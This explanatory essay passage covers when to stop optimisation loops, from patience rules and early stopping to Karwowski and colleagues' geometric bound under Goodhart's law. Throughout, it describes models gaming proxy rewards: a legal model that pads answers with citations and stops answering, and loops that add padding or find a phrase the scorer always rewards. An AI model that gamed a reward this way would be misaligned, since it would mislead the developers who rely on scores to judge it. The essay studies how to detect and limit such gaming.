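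At each retraining, they also measured the gap between the reward model's scores and the test results on the answers they had checked, hoping to use this gap as a warning sign of trouble. Over 15 retrainings, the gap had almost no rank correlation with how much the reward model was overrating the answers at the time (0.06, where they had required at least 0.5).

### A legal model that stops answering

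Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, tried a different warning sign, the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on yes-or-no legal questions, using a proxy that rewarded citing cases, using legal jargon and writing at length. The proxy was a hand-written formula instead of a learned model, and it did not depend on whether the answer was right.

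Over the training run, the proxy rose from about −0.5 to 1.7, while accuracy on 320 new questions fell from 50 to 7 per cent. The share of responses with a usable "yes" or "no" also fell, from 90 to 11 per cent, so the drop in accuracy doesn't clearly show that the model had become worse at law. The 256-token limit on responses may partly explain the missing answers. The proxy rewarded the model for filling that space, and the prompt asked for the answer at the end, where the limit may have cut it off. Sahoo and Shenk say that a test with a higher limit would settle whether this was the cause.

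Their diagnostic is the correlation between proxy and true reward over the last 128 responses, recalculated at each point in training. A value close to 1 means that responses that score well on the proxy also tend to be right, while a value near 0 means that a higher proxy score is no sign of a better answer. El-Mhamdi and Hoang followed a similar correlation as their threshold rose, but this one is measured during an actual training run.

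In this run the correlation stayed near zero throughout and finished at −0.020, which is indistinguishable from zero with 128 responses. A developer would have seen early on that the proxy was a poor guide. But the correlation didn't change when accuracy began to fall, so the developer couldn't have used it to choose the best moment to stop. The correlation was also zero in El-Mhamdi and Hoang's exponential case, where the goal stopped improving but didn't fall.

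The true reward that Sahoo and Shenk used also showed little of the damage. A right answer earned 1, a wrong one −1 and no answer 0. Before training, the model answered 50 per cent of the questions correctly and 40 per cent wrongly, for an average of 0.10. Afterwards it answered about 7 per cent correctly and about 4 per cent wrongly, for an average of 0.03. This measure gives almost the same score to a model that guesses and a model that says nothing. Calculating the correlation also requires the right answers, and anyone who has those could track accuracy instead.

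The gains in the proxy would not have been a reliable substitute. Sahoo and Shenk report three early checkpoints, with accuracy measured on 84 questions.

| Training step | Proxy reward | Gain | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | −0.350 | – | 50% |
| 30 | −0.342 | 0.008 | 44% |
| 45 | −0.088 | 0.254 | 33% |

A rule that ended training when the proxy gain between these checkpoints fell below 0.05 would have stopped at step 30, after a small drop in accuracy. Stopping there would have been partly luck, because each proxy figure is the average of a single batch of 32 responses and such a small gain could be noise. A rule that required two small gains in a row would have counted the jump at step 45 as progress and let training continue.

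## Stopping after several small gains in a row

A single small gain, like the one at step 30 of the legal model's training, may be just noise, so developers often wait for several in a row before stopping a loop. They usually call the required number the patience, k. The loop stops when each of the last k gains is at or below the gain threshold, ε.

### The rule on a ten-round trace

1. Choose ε and k, measure the starting score M₀ and set a counter to zero.
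2. Run one round, measure the new score Mₜ and calculate the gain, gₜ = Mₜ − Mₜ₋₁.
3. If gₜ ≤ ε, add one to the counter. Otherwise set it back to zero.
4. If the counter has reached k, halt. Otherwise return to step 2.

A gain counts as small if it is at most ε, which includes any fall in the score. Checking whether the largest of the last k gains is at most ε gives the same result as checking each of them separately.

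Suppose a developer tunes a question-answering program with ε set to 1 point and k set to 3, and always builds on the latest version, even if it scored worse than the one before. The scores below are invented. The last two columns show a variant that compares each score with the best earlier one.

| Round | Score | Gain | Small gains in a row | Gain over best so far | Small gains in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
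| 0 | 62.0 | – | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 68.0 | 6.0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| 2 | 71.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 3.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 72.0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 4 | 75.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 5 | 75.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 6 | 74.0 | −1.5 | 2 | −1.5 | 2 |
| 7 | 76.0 | 2.0 | 0 | 0.5 | 3 (halt) |
| 8 | 76.5 | 0.5 | 1 | | |
| 9 | 76.5 | 0.0 | 2 | | |
| 10 | 77.0 | 0.5 | 3 (halt) | | |

The loop stops after round 10 with a score of 77. With a patience of 1, it would have stopped after round 3 with a score of 72. With a patience of 2, it would have stopped after round 6, when the score had just dropped to 74.

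In *MAPRO*, Zhang, Ge and colleagues (2025) use this rule to decide when to stop rewriting the prompts of a team of language-model agents. Each agent has a small pool of candidate prompts. In every round, a language model scores the prompts and the hand-offs between agents, an algorithm finds the combination of prompts with the highest product of scores, and the team uses it to attempt a batch of tasks. Another model then proposes small edits to the chosen prompts. The loop stops when none of the last T gains in the validation score, such as the pass rate, exceeds a small tolerance ε. They suggest T = 3 and require only that ε is not negative.

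A plateau doesn't show that the loop has converged on an optimal set of prompts, as Zhang and colleagues take it to, because three rounds of poor edits would also halt the loop. The tolerance may also matter less than it seems to. For HumanEval-ET, a set of programming problems, they tune on 100 problems and keep 64 for the final test. A pass rate on 100 problems moves in steps of one point, so any tolerance below 1 point has the same effect as zero. On the other 64 problems, MAPRO raised the pass rate of a simple chain of agents from 71.9 to 80.2 per cent. But the comparison was with other optimisers, so it doesn't show whether three rounds is a good window.

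### Other ways to define a small gain

In the table, the best-so-far variant stops three rounds sooner, because the rise from 74 to 76 in round 7 mostly reversed an earlier drop. If a loop discards every version that scores worse, its score never falls and the two counts are the same.

Both versions can stop too early when progress is slow but steady. If the score rises by half a point every round, they halt after three rounds, even if it would have kept rising for fifty more. One fix is to update the reference score only when a new score beats it by more than ε, as the Ladder does with its margin, so that small gains can add up.

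Another variant averages the last k gains. The average is (Mₜ − Mₜ₋ₖ)/k, so the scores in between don't affect it. If all k gains are at or below ε, their average is too, so this variant never stops later than the original. In the table it would stop after round 6, because gains of 3.0, 0.5 and −1.5 average 0.67.

Some developers set the threshold as a percentage of the current score, so a threshold of 1 per cent is 0.6 points at a score of 60 and 0.9 points at 90. The choice between accuracy and error as the score then matters a good deal, because a rise in accuracy from 98 to 99 per cent is a relative gain of only 1 per cent but halves the error rate. Relative gains also make no sense for a score that can be zero or negative, like the proxy in the legal experiment.

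*Cost-aware Stopping for Bayesian Optimization* (Xie, Cai and colleagues, 2025) describes a rule without that problem, called the global stopping strategy. It compares an improvement with the interquartile range of earlier scores, which is the distance between their 25th and 75th percentiles. Adding a constant to every score, or multiplying them all by ten, doesn't change the comparison. However, a few rapid early gains can widen the range and make later gains look small.

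### Rules that wait for the error to rise

People who train neural networks have used related rules for decades. They usually track the error on a validation set, so lower is better, and measure time in epochs, or passes through the training data. In textbook diagrams, the validation error falls smoothly to a minimum and then rises as the network over-fits. Prechelt's *Early Stopping* (1998) shows a real curve with 16 local minima before severe over-fitting began at about epoch 400. The lowest point came at epoch 205. Stopping soon after an early minimum at epoch 45 would have cut training time to about a seventh, with a validation error only about 1 per cent higher.

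Prechelt compared three kinds of stopping rule:

- GL (generalisation loss) stops when the validation error is more than α per cent above its lowest value so far. If the lowest error is 9.4 and the current error is 9.6, the loss is 2.1 per cent, so GL with α = 2 would stop.
- PQ divides that loss by a measure of training progress, and stops when the quotient exceeds α. Progress is how far the average training error over the last five epochs lies above the lowest in those five, in parts per thousand. While the training error is still falling fast, PQ tolerates a larger rise in the validation error.
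- UP stops when the validation error has risen s times in a row, with one measurement every five epochs.

He tested all of them on 12 learning problems with 12 network shapes, three random splits of the data and three runs of each combination, for a total of 1,296 runs. Every rule returned the version with the lowest validation error seen before the stop. The table shows five of his 14 settings, with averages relative to GL at 2 per cent. The last column gives the share of runs in which the rule matched the lowest validation error found by any of the 14.

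| Rule | Training time | Test error | Found the lowest validation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| UP, 2 rises | 0.77 | 1.024 | 59% |
| GL, 2 per cent | 1.00 | 1.000 | 72% |
| UP, 4 rises | 1.57 | 0.997 | 67% |
| PQ, α = 3 | 3.10 | 0.988 | 80% |
| UP, 8 rises | 3.26 | 0.988 | 76% |

Raising s from 2 to 8 made training take more than four times as long and reduced the test error by about 3.5 per cent. Prechelt recommends a fast rule unless an improvement of that size is worth the extra time. He found no large difference between the three kinds of rule once he allowed for their speed. The networks were small by present standards, and he was cautious about extending the results to other settings.

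UP resembles a patience rule with ε set to zero, except that the error must rise each time, so a flat plateau would never trigger it. Prechelt therefore added a limit of 3,000 epochs and a second check that stops training when progress has almost ceased. The documentation that JuliaHub hosts for an early-stopping package defines patience as n consecutive increases in the loss, citing Prechelt's UP, but elsewhere patience often means the number of rounds without a new best score.

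These two definitions give very different results on a plateau. If the true error is constant and each measurement adds independent noise, there is a 1 in 24 chance that the next three measurements are each worse than the one before. The chance that none of the three beats the best of ten earlier measurements is 10 in 13, or 77 per cent.

### Accuracy makes long plateaus

The choice of score also affects how often a loop appears to stall. If a classifier choosing between two answers raises the probability of the right one from 0.30 to 0.45, it still picks the wrong one, so accuracy stays the same. Cross-entropy loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of that probability, falls from 1.20 to 0.80. A patience rule applied to accuracy would miss this improvement.

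Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, tested how much this matters. In the February 2026 version, they trained networks with a single hidden layer on 52 public datasets, using nine model sizes (from 0.3 to 50 parameters per training example) and ten data splits for each dataset. Training ran for up to 20,000 epochs. They then worked out where each run would have stopped with a patience of 10 or 50 epochs, and which epoch they would have chosen without early stopping.

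For each of the 468 combinations of dataset and model size, the study compared the test accuracy at the chosen epoch with the highest test accuracy at any epoch. The table shows how often the difference was not statistically significant for networks trained on cross-entropy. C-Loss is an alternative to cross-entropy designed to follow classification errors more closely.

| Patience | Chosen by cross-entropy | Chosen by C-Loss | Chosen by accuracy |
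|---|---|---|---|
| 10 epochs | 6.0% | 5.3% | 0.4% |
| 50 epochs | 4.9% | 6.2% | 0.4% |
| No early stopping | 5.6% | 6.8% | 2.6% |

Accuracy did worst in every row, and making the patience five times as long didn't help. Apicella and colleagues suggest that accuracy produces long plateaus and many ties, especially on small validation sets, so random fluctuations can end training at a local peak. They used 15 per cent of the training data for validation. For the smallest datasets, that is fewer than 20 examples, so one changed answer moves accuracy by more than five percentage points.

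The low percentages make the stopping rules look worse than they are. The chosen epoch can't beat the run's best test accuracy, which is partly luck, like the top score among 40 equally able candidates. If the chosen epoch falls slightly short in most of the ten splits, the difference will probably be statistically significant, however small it is. So 0.4 per cent doesn't mean that accuracy-based stopping produced poor models in the other 99.6 per cent of cases.

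A revised version of the paper measures the size of the shortfall instead, leaves out datasets with fewer than 1,000 examples, and adds image classifiers. It reaches a much more qualified conclusion. After a full training run, choosing the epoch with the best validation score on the metric that matters, such as accuracy, usually gave the smallest shortfall. When training was stopped using a patience of 20, a loss often but not always worked better. Someone who cares about accuracy could therefore use a loss to decide when to stop.

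### False stops and late stops

Noise can make a real gain look small, or make a round that produced no improvement look like it did. Suppose a developer measures accuracy on 200 questions and the true value is near 80 per cent. Each score has a standard error of about 2.8 points, as in the earlier example with 40 versions. If the errors of successive scores are independent, the measured gain from one score to the next has a standard deviation of √2 × 2.8, or about 4 points.

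Suppose each round brings a true gain of 2 points and ε is 1. The measured gain counts as small if noise lowers it by at least 1 point, a quarter of the noise's standard deviation. This happens in 40 per cent of rounds, so a patience of 1 would be almost useless.

Neighbouring gains share a measurement. If the middle score is low by chance, the gain before it looks too small and the gain after it looks too large. This gives neighbouring gains a correlation of −0.5, so the probability that both look small is only about 8 per cent. If they were independent, it would be 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent.

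The table extends the calculation to other values of k, and to a loop whose true gain has fallen to zero.

| Patience (k) | Chance that k given rounds all look small, true gain 2 | Chance of halting within ten rounds, true gain 2 | Average rounds before halting, true gain 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | almost 100% | 1.5 |
| 2 | 8% | 56% | 4.7 |
| 3 | 1% | 8% | 12.6 |

An 8 per cent chance of a false stop in each round becomes a chance of more than half over ten rounds. A patience of 3 makes false stops much rarer, but it also makes the loop slow to stop once there is nothing left to gain. Noise still produces a measured gain of more than 1 point in 40 per cent of useless rounds, and each such gain resets the counter. Without noise the loop would halt after three useless rounds, but with this much noise it runs for nearly 13 on average. Those extra rounds may matter if optimisation pressure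 also harms the goal.

Averaging the last three gains reduces the standard deviation of the noise to 1.3 points. With the same ε of 1, a rule based on this average reacts sooner than one that waits for three small gains in a row, but it makes more mistakes. When the true gain is 2, a given three-round average is 1 point or less 23 per cent of the time, compared with 1 per cent for three small gains in a row. When the true gain is zero, the figures are 77 and 12 per cent.

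The best-so-far rule has a different weakness, because one lucky score can set too high a standard. Suppose a version with a true accuracy of 80 per cent happens to score 86. The next three versions have true accuracies of 82, 84 and 86 per cent, and their scores match. None beats 86, so a patience of 3 stops the loop even though true accuracy was rising by 2 points a round.

These figures assume that each score has its own independent error. If the loop uses the same 200 questions every time and successive versions disagree on only 20 of them, as in the Ladder example, the noise is smaller and a true gain of 2 looks small about a third of the time. But if successive edits affect different questions and the program always answers a given question the same way, neighbouring gains may be nearly independent. Two small gains in a row would then have a probability of about 11 per cent, slightly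 more than in the noisier example.

A larger test would help more than waiting for more small gains in a row, because it reduces both false stops and late stops. If the errors are independent, the developer would need 3,200 questions to cut the standard deviation of a gain from 4 points to 1.

### How much improvement is left

Even with perfect measurements, the improvement still to come can't be estimated from a small gain alone. If every gain is a fixed fraction r of the one before, and the last gain was g, the remaining gains are gr, gr², gr³ and so on, which add up to g × r/(1 − r). After a gain of 1 point, the remaining gains total 1 point if r is 0.5, but 19 points if r is 0.95.

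Gains can also shrink in other ways. The four patterns below all have a gain of exactly 1 point in round 10.

| Gain in round t | Still to come in rounds 11 to 20 | Still to come in total |
|---|---|---|
| Halves each round | 1.0 | 1 |
| 100/t² | 4.6 | 9.5 |
| Falls by 5 per cent each round | 7.6 | 19 |
| 10/t | 6.7 | no limit |

The last pattern never runs out, because the sum of 1/t grows without limit, although very slowly. Rounds 11 to 100 would add another 23 points. (An accuracy score would have to stop at 100 per cent, but many reward-model scores have no upper limit.)

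Raising the patience, k, makes little difference to this problem. If the first round gains 1 point and each later gain is 5 per cent smaller than the one before, a rule with ε = 1 and k = 3 halts after gains of 1, 0.95 and 0.90, with about 17 points still to come. Waiting for more small gains protects against noise, but any such rule will still stop a loop that is improving slowly and steadily.

Earlier gains are more informative than the last one. If the last gain was 1 point and gains halve each round, the gain three rounds earlier was 8 points. If gains shrink by 5 per cent each round, it was less than 1.2 points. With little noise, a developer could tell these patterns apart and estimate r. The estimate helps only if the pattern continues, and it may not, because a loop that edits text may find a useful new kind of edit after a long plateau, as the household-task experiment suggests.

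### Setting the threshold from the cost of a round

The improvement a developer gives up by stopping is not always worth the cost of getting it. Suppose gains shrink by 5 per cent a round, the last one was 1 point, and a round costs as much as 1 point is worth. Every later round would cost more than its gain was worth, so the developer should stop even though 19 points remain. If a round cost only a tenth as much, she should run another 44 rounds, which would add 17 points and cost as much as 4.4 points are worth.

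The threshold ε should be the cost of a round divided by the value of a point. If a round costs £30 and one point of accuracy is worth £60 over the system's lifetime, ε should be half a point. However, ε should be compared with the next gain, which the last gain predicts only roughly.

The forecast can be quite wrong, as a classic search problem shows. Offers for a house arrive one at a time, each drawn independently from a known distribution, and seeing each one costs a fixed amount. According to *House-Hunting Without Second Moments*, four papers introduced and solved the problem in 1960 and 1961.

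Suppose the scores of possible prompts are spread evenly between 0 and 100, testing each prompt takes effort worth 2 points, and a developer can keep the best one she has tested. If the best score so far is b, the next prompt beats it with probability (100 − b)/100, and by (100 − b)/2 on average when it does. The expected improvement is therefore (100 − b)²/200, which equals 2 when b is 80. She should stop once her best score is 80 or more.

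This rule does not depend on recent gains. At a best score of 79, another test has an expected improvement of 2.2 points and is worth its cost, even if the last ten tests found nothing better. A rule with a patience of 3 and ε at zero would have a 49 per cent chance of stopping there, because that is the probability that three prompts in a row fail to beat 79. At 81, the expected improvement is 1.8 points, so she should stop even if the last prompt improved the score by 30.

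The textbook chapter *Monotone Stopping Rule Problems* shows that looking only one round ahead is optimal in monotone problems, with some extra conditions if the search can go on forever. A problem is monotone if, once another round isn't worth running, later rounds won't be either. The prompt example is monotone because the best score can only rise. Looking one round ahead may not be good enough in a loop where an edit that isn't worth making on its own makes a much better one possible.

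Options can also differ in cost. In the Pandora's box problem, which the economist Martin Weitzman solved in 1979, each closed box holds an unknown prize and has its own price for opening. A box's index is the value of the prize already in hand at which the expected improvement from opening the box would equal its price. If the prizes are independent, the best strategy is to open boxes in order of their index, highest first, and stop when the best prize found is at least as large as every remaining index. *Cost-aware Bayesian Optimization via the Pandora's Box Gittins Index* (2024) uses this result to choose which settings to test next.

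In practice, testing one setting usually reveals something about similar settings. Bayesian optimisation uses this information by fitting a probabilistic model to the results so far and predicting how untested settings will score. Xie and colleagues update the indices after each test and stop when no untested setting has an expected improvement greater than its cost. Suppose one setting has an expected improvement of 0.3 points and a cost equivalent to 0.1 points, while another has an expected improvement of 1 point and a cost equivalent to 2. Testing should continue with the first setting. A single threshold of 0.5 points for expected improvement would exclude that setting and select the second.

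The expected improvement depends on uncertainty as well as on the predicted score. If the prediction is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation s, and the best score so far is b, the expected improvement is s × (φ(z) + zΦ(z)). Here z is (μ − b)/s, φ is the height of the standard normal curve at z, and Φ is the area under the curve to the left of z. With a best score of 80, a setting predicted to score 79 has an expected improvement of 0.76 points if s is 3, but only 0.004 if s is 0.5. A plateau is therefore a better reason to stop when the search has covered the possibilities well than when many remain untested.

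Xie and colleagues prove that with either of two methods for choosing the next test, their rule does at least as well on average as stopping after the first test. They measure this by adding the total cost of testing to the shortfall from the best possible score. Many other combinations of search method and stopping rule failed to meet this standard in their experiments. They also warn that stopping after a fixed number of rounds without improvement can end a search too early or waste evaluations. But their own rule needs a reasonable model of the untested options, which a developer who uses a language model to propose new edits rarely has.

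### Setting the threshold from noise

Some developers choose ε so that a useless round seldom looks like progress. If the standard deviation is 4 points and ε is 6.6 points, a useless round will exceed ε only 5 per cent of the time. However, a round with a true gain of 2 points will fall below it 87 per cent of the time, so a patience of 3 would quickly halt a loop that was progressing well. The calculation also covers only one round at a time, so it does not provide the guarantee over repeated looks that a sequential test does.

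The threshold based on the cost of a round can be very different from the one based on noise. In the £30 example, a gain of half a point is worth having, but the developer can't distinguish it from zero with 200 questions. To reduce the standard deviation of a gain to half a point, the developer would need 12,800 questions if the errors were independent. The extra questions would make each round more expensive and so raise the smallest gain worth pursuing.

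## When a small gain warns that the goal may fall

A small gain is usually a reason to save effort, but in some loops it also shows that the goal has begun to fall. Suppose each round of tuning a question-answering program improves the real quality of its answers, which is 1 − e^(−t) after t rounds, and adds 0.05 of padding, meaning text that makes an answer longer but no more helpful. The measured score, M, is quality plus padding. Readers dislike padding, so the goal, G, is quality minus padding.

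| Round | Quality | Padding | Score (M) | Gain in M | Goal (G) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.632 | 0.05 | 0.682 | 0.682 | 0.582 |
| 2 | 0.865 | 0.10 | 0.965 | 0.283 | 0.765 |
| 3 | 0.950 | 0.15 | 1.100 | 0.136 | 0.800 |
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.20 | 1.182 | 0.081 | 0.782 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 0.25 | 1.243 | 0.062 | 0.743 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.30 | 1.298 | 0.054 | 0.698 |

The goal peaks after round 3. With ε at 0.10 and a patience of 1, the loop halts after round 4, one round late, when the goal has fallen by about 0.02. With ε at 0.05 it never halts, because padding alone adds 0.05 to the score every round and quality always adds a little more. By round 20 the goal would be back at zero.

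The threshold of 0.10 works because it is twice the padding added each round. A round that adds a to quality and b to padding raises the score by a + b and changes the goal by a − b. The goal therefore falls exactly when a is less than b, or equivalently when the score rises by less than 2b. If padding grew by 0.10 a round, the right threshold would be 0.20, and a loop with a threshold of 0.10 would run forever.

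The developer can't learn b from the gains alone. The gains settle at b once quality stops improving, but a steady gain of 0.05 a round could equally be real improvement.

A developer who knows b should go back one version when the rule halts the loop, because the small gain shows that the goal fell during that round. In the table, this returns her to the version where the goal peaked. More patience gives a worse result here, because with k set to 3 the loop runs until round 6, by which time the goal has dropped to 0.698.

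A late exploit does more damage. Suppose that in round 5 the loop finds a phrase that the scoring program always rewards, which raises the score by 0.5 and lowers the goal by 0.5. With ε at 0.10 and k at 2, the small gain in round 4 starts the count, but the gain of 0.562 in round 5 resets it. The loop halts after round 7, with the goal at 0.149. Without the exploit, it would have halted after round 5, with the goal at 0.743.

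### Policies as points and rewards as directions

A developer rarely knows the rate of padding but may have some idea of how much the score and the goal can differ overall. In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024) derive a stopping rule from a limit on that difference. They study an agent that moves between a finite number of states and earns a reward for each action. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state.

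Suppose an assistant receives simple and complex questions equally often and can answer each one briefly or at length. Let x and y be the shares of simple and complex questions, respectively, that it answers at length. Every policy is then a point (x, y) in a square. The corners are the four deterministic policies, such as always answering at length, and the centre is the policy of choosing by coin flip each time.

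Raters like long answers, especially to complex questions, so the proxy reward is M = x + 3y. Users also want long answers to complex questions, but long answers to simple ones annoy them, so the true reward is G = −x + 3y. Each reward corresponds to the direction in the square in which it rises fastest.

Karwowski and colleagues extend this picture to larger problems by representing each policy with its occupancy measure, which records how often the policy takes each action in each state, with less weight on later steps. The possible occupancy measures form a polytope, a shape with flat sides and no dents, whose corners all correspond to deterministic policies. To get a policy's average return, we multiply each occupancy by its reward and add the results, so every reward is still a direction.

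The angle θ between the true and proxy directions measures how much the two rewards differ. Karwowski and colleagues first remove any part of a reward that cannot affect the ranking of policies, so θ is zero only if both rewards rank all policies identically. For the assistant, cos θ is (−1 + 9)/10, or 0.8, so θ is about 37 degrees.

### Why the path bends

Suppose training starts from the coin-flip policy and always moves in the direction that raises the proxy fastest, a method called steepest ascent.

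| Point on the path | x | y | Proxy (M) | True reward (G) | Proxy gain per unit of distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.00 | – |
| Top edge | 0.67 | 1.00 | 3.67 | 2.33 | 3.16 |
| Corner | 1.00 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |

At first the path runs straight along the proxy's direction, which is less than 90 degrees from the true direction, so the true reward rises too. When y reaches 1, the assistant is answering every complex question at length. The only way left to raise the proxy is to lengthen the answers to simple questions, so the path turns and runs along the edge. The proxy still rises, but at less than a third of the earlier rate, and the true reward falls.

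A bend is not always harmful. If users slightly liked long answers to simple questions, with G = 0.5x + 3y, θ would be 9 degrees and the true reward would rise all the way to the corner, even though the path of the proxy would be the same.

In a larger polytope the path may bend many times, but Karwowski and colleagues prove that the proxy gain per unit of distance never increases along it. If a later stretch were steeper than an earlier one, a straight line from the start of the earlier stretch to the end of the later one would also be steeper than the earlier stretch. Because the polytope is convex, that line would lie inside it, and steepest ascent would have taken it instead. As the gains shrink, the path turns further from the proxy's direction, and the risk that following it lowers the true reward grows.

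This is the best theoretical reason to treat diminishing gains as a warning of harm. It also shows why real loops can find large exploits late. Steepest ascent picks the best of all available directions, while a program that rewrites its own instructions can try only the edits it happens to generate.

### The stopping condition

Let φ be the angle between the next step and the proxy's direction. The proxy's length is the fastest rate at which it can rise, so its gain per unit of distance is cos φ times that length.

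The true reward falls during the step if its direction is more than 90 degrees from the step. The developer knows only that the true direction is within θ of the proxy's. In the worst case it leans directly away from the step, at an angle of φ + θ. So some possible true reward falls exactly when φ + θ exceeds 90 degrees, which is the same as cos φ being less than sin θ. In terms of the proxy, the condition is:

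proxy gain ÷ distance moved < sin θ × proxy's length

This is Theorem 1 of the paper. It holds for any two policies, however the optimiser got from one to the other. If the condition is not met, no true reward within θ of the proxy can have fallen.

If θ is at most 10 degrees, sin θ is at most 0.17, so the developer should stop when the proxy gain per unit of distance drops below 17 per cent of the proxy's length. If θ could be 30 degrees, she should stop when it drops below 50 per cent. When the loop starts inside the polytope, the proxy score initially rises at a rate equal to the proxy's length, so these percentages are also fractions of the starting rate. At 90 degrees the threshold is the full length, and the loop can continue only while it moves exactly in the proxy's direction.

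For the assistant, the proxy's length is √10, or 3.16. With θ at 37 degrees, the threshold is 1.90. The rate along the top edge is 1.00, which is below the threshold, so training stops when it reaches the edge, where the true reward is highest on this path. If θ were 10 degrees, the threshold would be 0.55 and training would continue to the corner.

Corollary 1 applies the condition to a whole run. The optimiser checks each step and stops at the first one that meets the condition, keeping the policy from before that step. As in the padding model, the version to keep is the one before the small gain. If the gain per unit of distance never increases, this policy has the best worst-case true reward of any on the path. If the gain can increase, the rule may stop too soon, but the true reward is still safe from a fall. (Anyone who implements the rule should follow the corollary, because the pseudocode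 printed with the paper has the inequality the wrong way round and would continue while the gains were small.)

### Gain per round and gain per unit of distance

Karwowski and colleagues' threshold applies to the gain divided by the distance moved, whereas the rules in the previous section use the gain in each round. The two agree only if every round moves the policy the same distance. Halving the learning rate shortens each step and roughly halves the gain per round, even though the path hasn't changed direction. A long step can also gain as much as a short one in a better direction. A step of 0.3 along the assistant's top edge raises the proxy by 0.3, as does a step of 0.095 across the middle in the proxy's own direction.

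In the padding model, the gain per round shrinks throughout, but the gain per unit of distance rises until round 4, when the goal has just begun to fall. With distance measured in the plane of quality and padding, the gains per unit of distance in the six rounds are 1.08, 1.19, 1.37, 1.38, 1.20 and 1.08.

The angle between the score and the goal in that plane is 90 degrees, so the threshold equals the proxy's length, √2, or about 1.41. Under the theorem, the developer would therefore reject even the first round, which raised the goal by 0.58. At 90 degrees the goal could just as well be padding minus quality, so the rule has to allow for that. The simple threshold of 0.10 worked because the developer knew which part of the score was harmful and how fast it grew, which she couldn't have learned from the angle alone.

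Measuring distance does help with late exploits. Since the theorem covers any two policies, a step that raises the proxy a lot and lowers the true reward must move the policy a long way. With the assistant's threshold of 1.90, a harmful step that gained 0.5 would have to cover a distance of more than 0.26. A patience rule would count that gain as progress, but the geometric rule would reject it, provided θ was within the bound.

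### How often it helps and what it costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested this on small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares (some with a cliff to avoid), randomly generated environments with up to 512 states, and branching trees. In each environment they drew a true reward at random, made ten proxies by mixing it with another random reward in different proportions, and optimised each proxy at 27 levels of pressure. They used two optimisation methods, which both start near a random policy and end near the best policy for the proxy.

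The true reward fell from an earlier peak in 19.3 per cent of the 30,400 experiments. This share depends on how the proxies were generated, so it doesn't estimate how often real scores fail. Two random rewards with many components are usually almost at right angles, so the proxies ranged from nearly perfect to nearly unrelated to the goal. Proxies further from the goal tended to produce larger falls (a correlation of 0.29) and earlier peaks (−0.34). The number of states made no clear difference at the sizes tested.

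Under the stopping rule, the true reward never fell from a peak, but the rule often stopped optimisation while the true reward was still rising. The table shows how much true reward this lost with one of the two methods, and the figures for the other were nearly the same.

| Environment | Average loss of true reward | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| Grid with a cliff | 44% | 44% |
| Grid with a marked safe path | 41% | 36% |
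| Plain grid | 29% | 21% |
| Tree | 20% | 10% |
| Random | 10% | 0.1% |

In every kind of environment, the worst run lost practically all of it. There were also runs in which stopping early left the agent with more true reward, by as much as 62 per cent on the grids with a safe path. (Numerical problems left 320 experiments without a figure.)

The losses are large because the rule stops as soon as any true reward within θ of the proxy could fall, even though most of the others would usually keep rising. For the assistant, three quarters of the directions within 37 degrees of the proxy would still rise along the top edge. Losses were smaller when θ was small.

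Even in experiments where full optimisation would have lowered the true reward, stopping early often lost more of it than it saved. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line to these cases, in which the share of true reward lost by stopping early is 0.388 minus 1.863 times the size of the fall, measured on a scale where the worst policy scores 0 and the best scores 1. The line crosses zero at 0.21, so on average stopping early helped only if full optimisation would have lowered the true reward by more than about a fifth of the range. The fit is loose (R² of 0.23), but small falls were far more common than large ones. Karwowski and colleagues recommend the method mainly where avoiding a fall is essential.

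They also prove an upper limit on the shortfall from the best possible policy. If both rewards have length 1, the limit is the diameter of the polytope minus the distance travelled times cos θ. For the assistant, the limit is 0.99 and the actual shortfall is 0.21, so the limit doesn't help much in deciding whether the loss is acceptable.

The rule may stop when the path first reaches an edge, so the policy it keeps can also be partly random. The assistant would still choose at random which two thirds of the simple questions to answer at length. Its true reward is guaranteed only on average, and single runs can be much worse.

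### When the angle is wrong

If the developer sets θ too high, she stops too early. If she sets it too low, she loses the guarantee, and in the worst case the true reward falls as far as it would have with no stopping rule.

Suppose the assistant's developer compares the raters' opinions with users' opinions on a sample in which 95 per cent of the questions are complex. The two groups agree completely about complex questions, so weighting each kind of question by its share of the sample gives an angle of about 9 degrees. The rate along the top edge is 1.00, which is above the resulting threshold of 0.48, so training continues to the corner. The true reward falls from 2.33 to 2.00, as it would have without the rule.

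Underestimating a small angle can be just as serious. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* gives a very similar geometric description of a proxy that rewards an intermediate step. The angle between the proxy and the true reward is small, but the best policy for the proxy is at a completely different point. A developer who rounded that angle down to zero would set the stopping threshold to zero, and the loop would continue until it reached the proxy's best policy.

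Critics of the method object that Goodhart's law is mostly about scores that are close to the goal in familiar situations and far from it in others. Before there was a reward for dead cobras, hardly anyone bred cobras, so the number of dead cobras would have looked like an excellent proxy. The angle θ gives no special weight to the situations that actually occur. It counts disagreement about cobra farms even before any exist, so the true θ was large all along, but nobody who looked only at existing behaviour would have discovered this.

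One of the researchers behind the paper largely accepted this in an online discussion. Two rewards can seem close on the behaviour people have seen but be far apart by the paper's measure, and many standard examples of Goodhart's law are like this. He thinks the results are mainly useful for training that alternates between optimising the proxy and learning more about the true reward.

I think this reply is fair, but it moves the difficulty elsewhere.

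The theorem is sound, but someone still has to find the situations where the score and the goal disagree before the loop reaches them.

Karwowski and colleagues sketch a procedure that obtains a better proxy with a smaller bound on θ, for example from expert judgement, whenever the next step would meet the stopping condition. Optimisation continues only when the step is safe. They prove that the procedure eventually reaches the best policy for the true reward if the bounds shrink towards zero, but they did not test it at scale.

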